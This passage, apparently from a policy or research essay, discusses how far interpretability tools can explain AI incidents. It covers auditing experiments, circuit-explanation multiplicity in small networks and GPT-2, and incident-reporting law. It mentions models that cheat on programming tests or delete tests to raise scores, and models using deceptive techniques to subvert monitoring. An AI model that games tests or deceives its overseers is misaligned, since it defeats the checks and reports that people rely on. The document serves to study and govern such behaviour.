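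Steering models towards honesty often made them falsely confess to misbehaviour, which sent the investigator after false leads. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have used the same evidence better, so these results may underestimate the tools. But narrow training of this kind can leave traces that are easier to read than those of ordinary training, so the results may also overestimate the tools.

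AuditBench also sets a different task from attributing an incident. Its investigator has to discover what a model tends to do, whereas incident investigators already know what the model did and want to know why. A closer experiment would use two models that both delete tests, one because it learned to raise its score by any means and the other because it learned to misread the instructions. Investigators with and without internal access would have to say which was which, with one answer each instead of ten.

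### Several explanations of the same behaviour

Internal evidence would be much less useful if investigators could explain the same behaviour in several incompatible ways. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had learned XOR, a logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. There is more than one way to calculate XOR:

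- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

These formulas always give the same output, but they contain different steps. An engineer who wanted to disable the step "A and B" would find it only in the first formula.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, parts of the network that perfectly reproduced its behaviour on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, making 45,543 explanations in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two possible formulas and checking where the network might implement them. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways.

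Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that all these networks are tiny compared with a language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

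They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the model. For incidents, this is partly right. Investigators don't need to choose between candidate explanations if all of them imply that repairing an impossible test would have prevented the deletion. They do need to choose when the explanations predict different behaviour in untested situations, and a company that promises its fix will generalise is relying on those predictions.

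Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined the problem in GPT-2 small, a real but old and small language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". To find the circuit responsible, an analyst has to choose a search method, a way of removing components, a measure of success and several other settings. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of options, all taken from published software, and only 7,561 of them produced a circuit that could be turned into a standard statement about how the model worked.

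Two randomly chosen combinations of these settings led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour mainly to the model's early layers, and the next most common (28%) attributed it mainly to the late layers. Fixing the measure of success, the most influential setting, reduced disagreement to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only which layers mattered most, the combinations still disagreed 27.1% of the time. Random circuits of the same size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the analysis had found something real, but not much of it was stable across settings.

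Real analysts would probably agree more often than Mahale's combinations, because they tend to choose settings that are popular in their field. But as with doctors who use the Naranjo scale, agreement would not show that they were right. The study also covers only one model and one task, so we can't infer from it how often analysts of a current model would disagree.

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the inputs led the search to circuits with different parts but interchangeable functions. Mahale checked for this and found almost no relationship between how his circuits functioned, so interchangeable functions do not explain his result. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping one set of examples of a concept for an equivalent set can produce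 a substantially different circuit. An investigator who presents a circuit as the cause of an incident should therefore repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings and examples, and report how often the conclusion changed.

Developers could avoid some of this by building models that are easier to interpret. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which their company, Guide Labs, trained to pass its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts. For any output, the model can identify the parts of the prompt, the concepts and the training data connected with it. These correspond to the trigger, the internal process and the origin in training.

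Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the developer's own results, and an eight-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. Retrieving training data that resembles an output also does not show that the data caused it. But if the approach works for larger models, an interpretability requirement would be much easier to meet. The approach would not help with incidents involving models that developers have already built in the usual way.

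### What the law asks for

Incident-reporting rules require much less than an explanation of what happened inside the system. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report such an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 otherwise.

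The causal link in Article 73 is between the system and the harm, so a provider can establish it without knowing what happened inside the model. If a medical AI system recommends ten times the right dose and the patient dies of an overdose, the provider must report the death even if no one can explain the recommendation. This makes sense for a reporting rule, because few interpretability studies would be finished by the ten-day deadline.

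The provider must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects both behavioural and internal evidence, since investigators need the original model to collect either. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems don't yet apply, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

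The Act does require explanations elsewhere. Mahale quotes provisions that providers of high-risk systems must document "the general logic of the AI system" and that people affected by certain decisions have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". Neither provision mentions circuits or activations, and a provider might satisfy both by describing the system's inputs, training and main decision factors. Mahale's results give regulators good reason not to treat a single circuit as sufficient documentation.

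According to Sidhu and colleagues, the incidents that must be reported under California's SB 53 include a frontier model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit deception does not count. The developer normally has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. A developer could read "deceptive techniques" as a description of what the model did, such as falsifying a log, or as a claim about what the model knew. The first reading is easier to apply within 15 days, and it does not make the report depend on whether a probe for deception works.

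The new EU Product Liability Directive deals with compensation instead of reporting, and it covers software, including AI. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if the claimant proves the defect, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume the causal link. If technical or scientific complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

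Companies can rebut these presumptions, and interpretability evidence could matter most in court when they try. An injured person rarely has access to a model's weights, so requiring them to explain its internals would make most claims impossible. The company does have access, and might argue from a circuit or a probe that something other than the alleged defect produced the harmful output. It could also try many of the thousands of defensible combinations of settings and show the court only the analysis that favoured it, as a drug company can publish only its positive trials. A court could reduce this risk by requiring the company to choose its settings in advance and to let the claimant's expert examine the same model.
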